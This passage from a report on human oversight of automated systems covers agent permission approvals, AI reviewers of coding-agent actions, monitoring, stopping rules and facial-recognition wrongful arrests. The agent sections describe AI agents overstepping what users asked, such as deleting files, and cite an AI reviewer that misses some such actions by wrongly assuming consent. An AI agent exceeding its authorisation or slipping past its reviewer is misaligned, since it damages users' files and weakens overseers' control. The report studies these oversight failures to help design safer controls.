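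When there are too many alerts, analysts may suppress whole categories or read only those that the software rates as severe, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). *CORTEX* (2025) describes software that imitates analysts' past decisions, closing harmless alerts and passing on critical ones. If those analysts missed real attacks because they were skimming, the software may learn to dismiss similar attacks. Closing an alert can be risky even though it changes nothing on the network, because analysts may never look at that alert again. Security operations centres that use such software therefore need to check a sample of the closed alerts.

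Agents can also ask permission before they act. The most detailed evidence comes from coding agents, which run commands on programmers' computers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they examine a whole plan more critically than one command among hundreds.

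*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval does not prove that users trust the agent, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for their approval. In 31, they had approved a command without enough information, because the request showed the command but not its effect on their files.

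Anthropic also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which the computer would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

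People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven. The approval requests concerned ordinary matters such as spending money, and more than a third were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a long session. Security analysts' work is closer to what Anthropic's testers did.

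Yan also tested limits set beforehand, by having another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting things or sending information. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, 133 went through because a participant approved them when asked. A cap of 100 isolations an hour works differently because it stops the software without asking anyone. If an analyst can raise the cap with one click, it may offer little more protection than Yan's "ask" rules.

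### When a second AI system reviews first

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second AI system can take over most approvals. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For other actions, a quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check examines the flagged actions. The reviewing system receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's arguments for them, because those might be persuasive but wrong.

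In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that had exceeded users' wishes, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must automatically stop and ask a person, or shut down if nobody is available.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly authorise deleting its history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automated reviewers work better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. A security team could therefore authorise an agent to "isolate infected laptops in the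 sales office" instead of telling it to "deal with the infection".

Anthropic also gave its AI reviewer the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. The published totals allow a direct comparison.

| | AI blocked the command | AI allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The AI alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and adding the people's decisions would have raised this only to 89.6%. The people caught 15% of the commands that the AI blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A deployer therefore can't assume that a person will catch what the AI misses, since both may fail on the same cases.

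Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run for longer, so a deployer should repeat this test with its own staff and commands. The company has made automated review the usual starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may have information the AI lacks, such as which server a hospital needs that night.

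### Whether some actions should always wait for a person

Some defenders argue that attacks now move too fast for human approval. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, wrote in testimony to the House hearing that defenders must observe, decide and act faster than their adversaries. CrowdStrike sells fast automated defence, so it has an interest in this argument. Hawley, who is generally sceptical of automation, gives an example that supports the argument. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped letting Patriot units fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed them from combat, because there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is incoming.

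Others want people to keep making certain decisions even though this causes delay. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. Swalwell told the CrowdStrike hearing that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

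On computer networks, a deployer can often combine speed with human control by splitting the response into two steps. The software isolates an infected computer at once, then waits for a person to approve erasing its disk. Isolation stops the infection from spreading, so the wait does little harm.

The disagreement is harder to settle when an action is both urgent and harmful if wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *D* the damage from waiting when it is right, *W* the damage from a wrong action and *c* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never rejects a correct action, waiting reduces the expected damage when:

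(1 − p) × c × W > p × D

Suppose software concludes that a hospital server is infected and should be shut down, and it is 90% likely to be right. A wrong shutdown would cost £1 million, and waiting ten minutes for a reviewer during a real attack would cost £50,000. The wait costs £45,000 on average. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong shutdowns saves £50,000 on average, so the wait is just worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, saves only £13,600. The hospital cannot know whether the wait makes patients safer without measuring the catch rate.

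People who want some actions always to wait, whatever harm the delay causes, can object that such figures are least reliable for rare disasters. Nobody at Knight had estimated the chance that abandoned code would start trading, and an estimate of the risks made beforehand would probably have left it out. This is a good reason to be cautious about irreversible actions, but the damage from waiting can be just as hard to estimate. A fixed rule to wait makes most sense for actions such as erasing a disk once isolation has contained the threat. It is much harder to defend for a battery under missile attack, where waiting may also kill people.

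A deployer that adopts such a rule also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the software goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer, the rule only delays the action. If it waits indefinitely, someone with the authority to decide has to be on call day and night.

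## Monitoring a live system, stopping it and correcting its errors

A person on call can stop a faulty system only if they know it is faulty. Tests before launch cannot show this, because they do not cover the cases that arrive later or how staff handle them. The deployer therefore needs to record each live decision and have a way to find errors that nobody reports.

### What to record for each decision

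The table uses an invented case from a benefits office.

| Record | Example | What staff can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application with a blank income field | Whether bad data caused the decision |
| Version | Fraud model 3.2 | Which other decisions the same fault affected |
| Threshold | 50 points | Whether someone had changed the setting |
| Output | 62 points, refer to investigator | What the reviewer saw |
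| Reviewer | Staff code | Whether some reviewers miss more errors than others |
| Time taken | 48 seconds | Whether the reviewer could have read the file |
| Reasons | "Undeclared income" | Whether the reviewer checked the facts |
| Final outcome | Claimant won an appeal four months later | Whether the decision was right |

The final outcome is the easiest thing to leave out of a log because it arrives last. A log that ends when the reviewer clicks "approve" will record the decision as a success, even if it later proves wrong.

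Essex Police publish a fairly detailed log of their live facial recognition. The entries for 16 deployments listed on the force's website add up to 145 alerts, 118 correct interventions, one incorrect intervention and 44 arrests. The force counts all 145 alerts as correct, but in at least 26 cases officers recorded no intervention, so nobody seems to have spoken to the person and confirmed who they were. In those cases, the label "correct" depends on an operator's comparison of two images, a task at which even passport officers often fail. The log gives no reasons for the lack of intervention, so readers can't tell whether officers chose to let these people go or lost them in the crowd.

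The incorrect intervention is also odd, because the entry for that deployment lists no incorrect alerts. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the form wrongly. Either way, a count of false alerts would not include the intervention.

### What to chart each month

For each group, the deployer should chart cases, flags, wrong flags, overrides, successful appeals and the typical review time. The chart should show counts as well as percentages, because a doubling of wrong flags from one to two is probably chance, but a rise from 100 to 200 needs an explanation.

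Very accurate systems produce too few errors for a monthly chart to be useful. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in 2024–25. Spread evenly over six demographic groups, that is one per group about every seven months, so each group's count would be zero in most months. A running total over one or two years is more informative, as long as someone also examines each false alert when it happens.

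### Errors among people nobody flagged

Most offices investigate only the cases their system flags, so they learn about its false positives but not its false negatives. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 benefit claims, and investigators find serious errors in 200 of the flagged claims. The office knows that 40% of the flags were right, but it does not know what share of all claims with serious errors the software caught, because no one investigated the other 9,500.

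To estimate the share of bad claims that the software catches, the office can check a random 500 of the 9,500 claims that the software passed. If 10 of the 500 contain serious errors, the rate is 2%, which suggests about 190 bad claims among the 9,500. In that case, the software caught 200 of about 390 bad claims, or 51%. With a sample of this size, the number of missed claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 350, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 37% to 66%.

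The sample can also reveal a bias that doesn't show up in the flagged cases. Suppose the claims come equally from two groups, and investigators found 100 bad claims among those flagged in each group. If eight of the ten errors in the random sample came from group B, the software would have caught about 72% of the bad claims in group A but only 40% in group B. Ten errors are too few to rule out chance, so the office should check more claims before it changes anything.

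Police cannot take such a sample from a live camera, because the software deletes every face that raises no alert, but they can test the system by placing known people in the crowd. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers did this in Chelmsford with 188 actors, who walked past cameras on marked Essex Police vans. At the force's threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory had measured 89% for the same supplier's software at the same threshold, using recorded footage.

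This difference matters more to the police than anything in the deployment log. After Essex resumed its deployments in 2026, the first 22 produced 173 alerts. The log would look the same whether the system still caught half of the listed people who walked past and missed about 168 others, or caught 89% and missed about 21.

### Nine wrong alerts and several error rates

Western Australia's police tried live facial recognition from June to October 2026. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, and gives the error rate as 0.00065%. That rate is the number of incorrect alerts as a percentage of all faces. As a percentage of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%.

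Both figures are correct, but only the second helps an officer decide whether to believe an alert. The next table adds the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 results, as reported by POST. The number of London faces is estimated from the published error rate.

| | Western Australia | Metropolitan Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | about 3.3 million |
| Alerts | 292 | 2,077 |
| Wrong alerts | 9 | 10 |
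| Wrong alerts per face | 0.00065% | 0.0003% |
| Share of alerts that were wrong | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Arrests | 122 | 962 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | about 11,300 | about 3,500 |

The Australian system made about twice as many mistakes per face as the London one, and more than six times as many per alert. Most of the extra difference comes from a lower base rate in Western Australia, where the cameras raised an alert for about one face in 4,700, compared with one in 1,600 in London.

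Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, had warned that a false alarm rate of 0.1% would cause many false alarms in a large crowd, IT Brief Australia reported. At that rate, the trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts instead of nine, so the group's example was far too pessimistic for this system. The state's privacy watchdog was instead concerned about collective harm to privacy, according to Biometric Update. The number of faces scanned per arrest is more relevant to that concern than any error rate.

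Correct alerts may also lead to few arrests. Half of the Australian alerts, 146, identified registered sex offenders, and officers then spoke to them. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office. Police consider these checks useful for supervising offenders, but anyone weighing the benefits should count them separately from arrests.

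The London rail pilot had scanned more than 500,000 faces by the end of September. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the pilot cost £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The pilot's error rate per face, about 0.0002%, was lower than that of either trial in the table.

Even the number of faces scanned can be uncertain. Essex Police report four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", or about one in 27,000. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the force scanned 2.5 million people, which would make the error rate much lower, at one in 625,000. Earlier, Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported 383,356 match attempts in just 38 deployments. The force may have counted different things at different times, or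 made a mistake. Its website also equates a false positive rate of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces, but one in 57,000 is about 0.002%. A published error rate should come with the two numbers used to calculate it and a definition of each.

Comparing false positive rates between groups is harder still. To calculate the rate for Black passers-by, a force needs to know how many passed the camera, but the software has deleted the images of their faces. Observers could count a sample of the crowd by eye, without recording identities. They would sometimes misjudge ethnicity, but their count would still give a better denominator, though a rough one, than the population of the whole county.

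### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a system is producing arrests or savings, its managers have a reason to explain away bad results, so they should agree before launch on a rule for when to stop it. The table gives an example for a police force.

| Question | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Who may suspend the system? | The commander at the scene can stop one deployment, and a senior officer outside the project team can stop all of them |
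| On what evidence? | Three false alerts in any 100, or a credible test that finds unequal errors |
| What replaces it? | Officers look for the most dangerous people on the list by ordinary methods |
| What must staff show before restarting? | A new test finds that the fault has gone, and someone outside the team approves |

The number of false alerts that triggers a stop should be high enough that chance alone rarely produces it. If 0.5% of alerts are normally false, the chance of three or more false alerts in a set of 100 is about 1.4%. If a fault raises the rate to 5%, the chance is about 88%. Stopping after one false alert would detect the fault sooner, but the force would also stop during about 39% of sets when the rate was still 0.5%.

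Whatever replaces a stopped system needs monitoring too. When Amsterdam dropped its welfare model, it went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. Stopping a system also means losing whatever good it was doing. The Home Office points to Croydon in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in about six months and the police reported a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the year before. It is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to the cameras without figures for similar areas that had none. In Essex, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime, according to Big Brother Watch.

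### How Essex paused and restarted

Essex Police had a very low rate of false alerts, so a rule based on false alerts alone would probably never have made them stop using the system. They stopped because a test with actors found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups, and more likely to identify men than women.

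Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. This is unfair, even though everyone the system correctly identifies is on the list, because two people wanted for the same offence would run different risks of arrest. The best remedy is to catch more of the other offenders, and the researchers suggested a lower threshold.

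The force's last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes what happened next. The force asked its supplier to improve the software, examined the outcomes of earlier deployments, and consulted a local data ethics committee. Three months after the Cambridge report, the National Physical Laboratory judged the system equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss dangerous people, and against one below 50 except in an exceptional case. The force kept the threshold at 55, where it had been since 2024.

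Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's results for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches.

The force deserves credit for pausing and for publishing both studies. The case for restarting was weaker than it looks, because most of the evidence was about a different kind of error. The researchers had found unequal rates of missed matches, and a run of deployments without false matches doesn't show whether those rates are now equal. The force's review of earlier outcomes doesn't show this either. It found no disparity following an alert, intervention or arrest, but those records don't include people the cameras missed.

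The laboratory's result is relevant to missed matches, but it is less reassuring than "equitable" suggests. The software identified 94% of Black men and 86% of White men. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as in the Cambridge test, so the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions.

Essex Police also write that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to prove a bias, but the force should have mentioned this result.

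The supplier says it has reduced the disparity. The force could check this by repeating the test with actors on the updated software. If the true catch rates were 60% for one group and 45% for another, the force would need about 170 people in each group, each passing the camera once, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 340 is considerably more than the 188 actors in the first test, but the cost would be modest for a system that scans hundreds of thousands of faces.

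Essex also had no rule about telling the public. Most people learned of the pause when the data protection regulator mentioned it in March 2026, almost seven months after the last deployment.

### What outside auditors find

The ICO has audited five police forces' use of facial recognition. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* summarises the regulator's August 2026 report. The auditors found inconsistent compliance and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Forces needed clearer senior responsibility, better training and better records of where images came from and who received them. They also needed to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

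These audits are good at finding missing policies and poor records, but they are not designed to measure how often the software or the officers make mistakes. The ICO gave Essex a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition while the cameras were switched off over possible bias. The rating covered data protection, so it did not contradict the decision to switch them off, but the public could easily take it as a judgement on the technology. Auditors may also examine only what the force has agreed to. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO settled the scope of the first audit with South Wales and Gwent Police beforehand.

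The regulator, the ICO, leaves police forces to test for bias themselves. In March 2026 it said that all of them should do so routinely, and that the tests should cover bias from the composition of watchlists. Two months later, Essex Police wrote that they do not normally collect demographic data on their watchlists, because they select people solely on crime data and intelligence. The Amsterdam model showed that a trait can affect the result even when it is left out of the selection. Without demographic data, Essex Police cannot do the watchlist test the ICO asked for.

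The watchdog the government proposed in November would have more power. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office. Court action is slow, so forces would still need their own stopping rule.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. The ratio also cannot show whether the rejected candidates were suitable, because it compares selection rates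 rather than error rates.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In a search that Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can say that a manager makes the real decision and publish nothing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has no such tool or is hiding a bad result.

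New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

People affected by a decision often know things that no auditor does, such as whether they earned the income on a tax record. To use that knowledge, a deployer has to tell them about the decision, give reasons specific enough to dispute, and let them appeal to someone who can change it.

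To contest an error, people need to know that a system has flagged them and why. A sign saying that cameras are in use does not tell a passer-by that they have been flagged, and "our system identified a risk" gives them nothing specific to answer. A claimant who is told "your form gives your income as £900, but the tax record shows £1,400" can reply, for example, that the record belongs to someone with the same name. When police have good grounds to keep a search secret, the suspect cannot object to it, so a judge or an independent inspector should check a sample of these searches.

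The person who hears the appeal should not be the original reviewer, and should look at the evidence before the score. They also need the power to undo the decision's effects. If a benefits office stops someone's payments during a four-month appeal, the claimant may have lost their home by the time they win. If the office continues the payments, it will sometimes pay people who turn out not to qualify, but that money is usually easier to recover than a lost tenancy.

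Deployers often cite low numbers of complaints as evidence that a system works. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of South Wales Police's 2,470 facial recognition alerts were wrong, yet the force said that no member of the public had complained about the trial (Fortune, 2018). Most people the system wrongly flagged probably never knew. In New York, the city agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, but three-quarters of test calls by the comptroller's auditors to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

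Complaints can reveal only a small share of a system's errors. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If 30% of the people affected learn that software was involved, a fifth of those know how to complain, and half of those who know how actually do, the office gets 30 complaints. Comparing complaints by group can also mislead, since people who speak the language poorly or fear the authorities may be the least likely to complain.

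### Looking for similar cases

Few people complain, so for each successful appeal there are probably others affected by the same error who did not appeal. Correcting only the appealed case would leave their decisions wrong.

Suppose the claimant in the first table wins because the software treated the blank income field as zero. The office can search its log for every decision in which version 3.2 processed a blank income field. If it finds 1,200, and 300 of them led to a suspended payment, staff should review those 300 first and contact the people affected without waiting for them to appeal. They should then check whether earlier versions had the same fault. If the cause was a careless reviewer, staff should check that reviewer's other decisions. The office also has to send the correction to anyone who received the wrong result, such as a housing department or another police force.

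Essex Police traced their four false alerts to poor-quality images and had the supplier recalibrate the system, which now rejects such images automatically. This should prevent similar false alerts, but the system could miss people on the watchlist when it rejects their images. The force should check how many images the system rejects, and whether it rejects images of one group more often than others.

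These searches depend on how long the deployer keeps its records. Essex deletes watchlists within 24 hours and camera footage within 31 days, unless an investigation or complaint requires it for longer. This protects the privacy of thousands of passers-by, but the footage may be gone if someone complains after six weeks. Officers could tell people about the deadline whenever they stop them, and the force could keep the record of each false alert longer than its other records.

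## Facial recognition matches that police and shops failed to check

A record of each match also lets an outsider find out whether anyone checked it before acting on it. HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, examined this in 2026 at the Home Office's request. Its report, published on 11 November, covers police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, and deals only with retrospective searches, not live cameras.

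### What the police inspectors found

Police are supposed to treat a face match as intelligence, which can suggest whom to investigate but cannot prove who committed the crime. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators did not know this, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

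Earlier in the process, users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces, which made the results less reliable. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Deleting them on time would have protected the people in them from a false match, even if the later checks were careless.

The Home Office had given a very different picture 11 months earlier. Its *Summary* of the laboratory tests said that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and that both must seek other evidence before anyone acts. It added that these safeguards had "always been in place" and that police were confident they protected the public from the algorithm's bias. The inspectors found that some reviewers, though present, did not know what kind of information they were reviewing, which a list of procedures cannot show.

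"Some investigators" and "a small number of cases" could describe a rare lapse or a serious problem. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches returned a possible match, which is roughly 215,600 searches, or 590 a day. If officers acted without enough checking after one in 1,000 of these, about 216 people a year would be affected. A force could measure the real rate by asking an independent investigator to review a random sample of matches that led to an arrest and record what other evidence was in the file at the time.

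Many possible matches probably yield no useful lead. A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found evidence of a positive match or lead in only 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%. The Scottish figure includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images and may miss unrecorded successes, so it is not directly comparable with the 74%. Still, the gap suggests that much depends on the people who sort through the candidates.

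Those people may soon have more to sort. In 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to compare an investigation's images with the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This is sensible advice if it solves crimes that police would otherwise abandon, but checking matches takes time. If proper enquiries took two hours for each search that returned a match, the 215,600 searches would need about 431,000 hours a year, or roughly 250 full-time investigators. The true figure is probably lower because operators can dismiss many candidates at a glance, but a force that increases its searches without adding investigators is likely to check matches more quickly and less well.

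Kathryn Stone, the inspector of constabulary who commented on the report, called for a clearer legal framework, stronger national standards and better governance. Some of the faults could be fixed without a new law. For example, a force could refuse to approve an arrest after a face match until the investigator has recorded at least one piece of evidence unrelated to the person's appearance.

### A burglary 100 miles away

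The arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows why the evidence should be of a different kind. On 8 January 2026 police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, because a search of the Police National Database had matched CCTV footage of the burglar to his custody photograph.

Officers checked the facial recognition match that led to Choudhury's arrest. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, quote Thames Valley Police as saying that the arrest was based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. Choudhury says that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and that they had little in common except curly hair.

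Even a careful visual check would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because face searches turn up lookalikes. If one photograph in 100,000 looks enough like the burglar to fool an officer, a database of 19 million contains about 190 of them. The likeness would have been strong evidence if an officer had already suspected Choudhury for some other reason, but it proved little when it came from a search of millions of faces.

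*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) lists what Choudhury's solicitor regards as ignored warning signs: his distance from the burglary, his lack of any convictions, and a photograph taken more than four years before the burglary. None of these would clear a suspect, but together they were a good reason to ask where Choudhury had been that day. When the police came to arrest him, he offered them evidence of work meetings in Southampton, but they took him into custody anyway.

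Police held Choudhury for close to ten hours and released him at 2 a.m. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they had compared the footage with his picture and knew he was not the suspect. If so, they cleared him only after he had spent hours in a cell, using a comparison they could have made before the arrest.

Thames Valley Police have apologised for the distress but deny that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling influenced it. Choudhury is seeking damages for alleged false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

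Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the photograph. They have now taken a second, more recent one, which the software could also wrongly match to a suspect.

### When the reviewer chose the 32nd candidate

In a South Wales case, the reviewer seems to have judged the match less well than the software did. A member of the public reported a stalker and gave police a picture, which an officer ran through the force's facial recognition system. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, an account by the claimant's barristers' chambers, One Pump Court, says the software ranked the claimant, a Black man, 32nd among its suggestions. His score was 37.3%, far below the 70% that the chambers describe as a reasonable level.

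The operator still named him as a possible match, and officers went to his address and arrested him. The force later settled his claim. Wilding and Booth report that in January 2026 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man, apparently the same person, whom they had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours.

The software had rated 31 other people as more similar, so automation bias does not explain this mistake well. A long list gives an operator many chances to find someone who looks right, and the investigator then receives a mistaken choice as a match that a trained person has confirmed. The force could have prevented this with a setting that hid all candidates below 70%, but this would also have hidden any true matches with low scores. A less drastic rule would let operators look further down the list but require a second person to judge any low-scoring candidate without knowing the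 first person's choice.

### The police record and its gaps

Police have a good case for using these searches. An image from a doorbell camera may be the only lead in a burglary, and without a search, officers may have to rely on someone recognising the face. The government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives examples including 79 admitted burglaries and 19 arrests after disorder. The searches also help identify missing people and the dead. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

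As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. They made more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. If there were really no wrongful arrests, this would be an extraordinarily good record.

But the figure depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says that police do not log retrospective searches, so people can become suspects without learning why. Without a log, a force may also be unable to connect a wrongful arrest to the search that led to it.

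Police forces and the people they arrest can also disagree about whether an arrest was wrongful. In Britain, an arrest can be lawful even if the suspect is innocent, provided the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion and a good reason to make the arrest. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but they still consider it lawful. An officer also told him there was no need to raise the case for wider organisational learning, because senior staff were already reviewing the technology. A national count of wrongful arrests that relied on such decisions could stay at zero for a long time.

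The record also leaves out searches of a force's own collection, like the one in South Wales, and people officers questioned but did not arrest. Police arrested Choudhury less than two months after police chiefs reported the figure of zero.

Live cameras have a more convincing record, because police log every alert. The BBC reports that none of the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 followed a false alert. The system wrongly flagged ten people; officers did not stop four of them and presumably stopped the other six. If officers ruled out all four by looking at them, that check caught 40% of the errors, but it caught fewer if any of the four simply walked away. Talking to the people they stopped then prevented the remaining errors from leading to arrests.

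A person stopped beside a camera can usually show who they are, though it took Shaun Thompson about 30 minutes. After a retrospective search, officers may decide to arrest a suspect before speaking to them. These officers have more time to check the match than an officer in the street, but the suspect cannot correct a mistake until the police arrive at the door.

### Three arrests in the United States

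In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop. Face-search software later flagged the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, as a likely match to the thief on the security video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, according to DailyAI, by which time they had had 15 months to check where he was on the day of the theft.

Two checks followed the match. Before the arrest, police showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams but had seen the thief only on the video. After the arrest, Williams held the picture of the thief next to his own face, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. As in Choudhury's case, comparing the image with the person in front of them revealed a mistake that comparing photographs had missed.

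Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away. They rejected this alibi, and their key evidence against it was a facial recognition match between his photograph and an image of the suspect.

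The authorities later cleared Dillon, who in June 2026 joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) against the police department and others. The plaintiffs allege that police let an "error-prone" system "stand in for an investigation". If the police used the match as CBS News describes, they reasoned in the wrong order. An alibi is one of the best ways to test a face match because it comes from a different source, and an officer who rejects the alibi because of the match has assumed that the match is right.

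Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after a wrong facial recognition match linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, according to a CaraComp headline. Someone accused of a crime in a distant state has often left evidence of being at home that day, such as card payments, phone records or a shift at work. Police can usually ask for these records before an arrest, when a week's delay does the person no harm. After an arrest, any delay in checking them keeps the person in jail longer.

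CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The count is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches American police made and the number of arrests that followed.

### How a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among pictures of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, that is good independent confirmation only if the witness has no more reason to pick an innocent suspect than a filler.

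A face search breaks this condition. The software chose the suspect because he looks like the offender, while the fillers may match only a general description, such as "a heavily built man in his forties". An honest witness with a fairly accurate memory will therefore tend to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

The table uses invented figures for 100 line-ups, and the suspect is guilty in half of them. Witnesses pick 70% of the guilty suspects in both columns. They pick 10% of the innocent suspects whom police found through a mistaken tip-off, but 50% of those whom the software chose because they looked like the offender.

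| | Suspects from tip-offs | Suspects from face searches |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Innocent suspects picked | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Share of picked suspects who are guilty | 88% | 58% |

The witness's choice raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 88% after a tip-off, but only to 58% after a face search. Yet both case files would record, in the same words, that a witness identified the suspect. A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant might therefore count the match and the witness's choice as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the choice adds little to the match.

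Williams's line-up was even weaker because the contractor had no memory of the theft and could only compare Williams's photograph with the video, as the software had already done.

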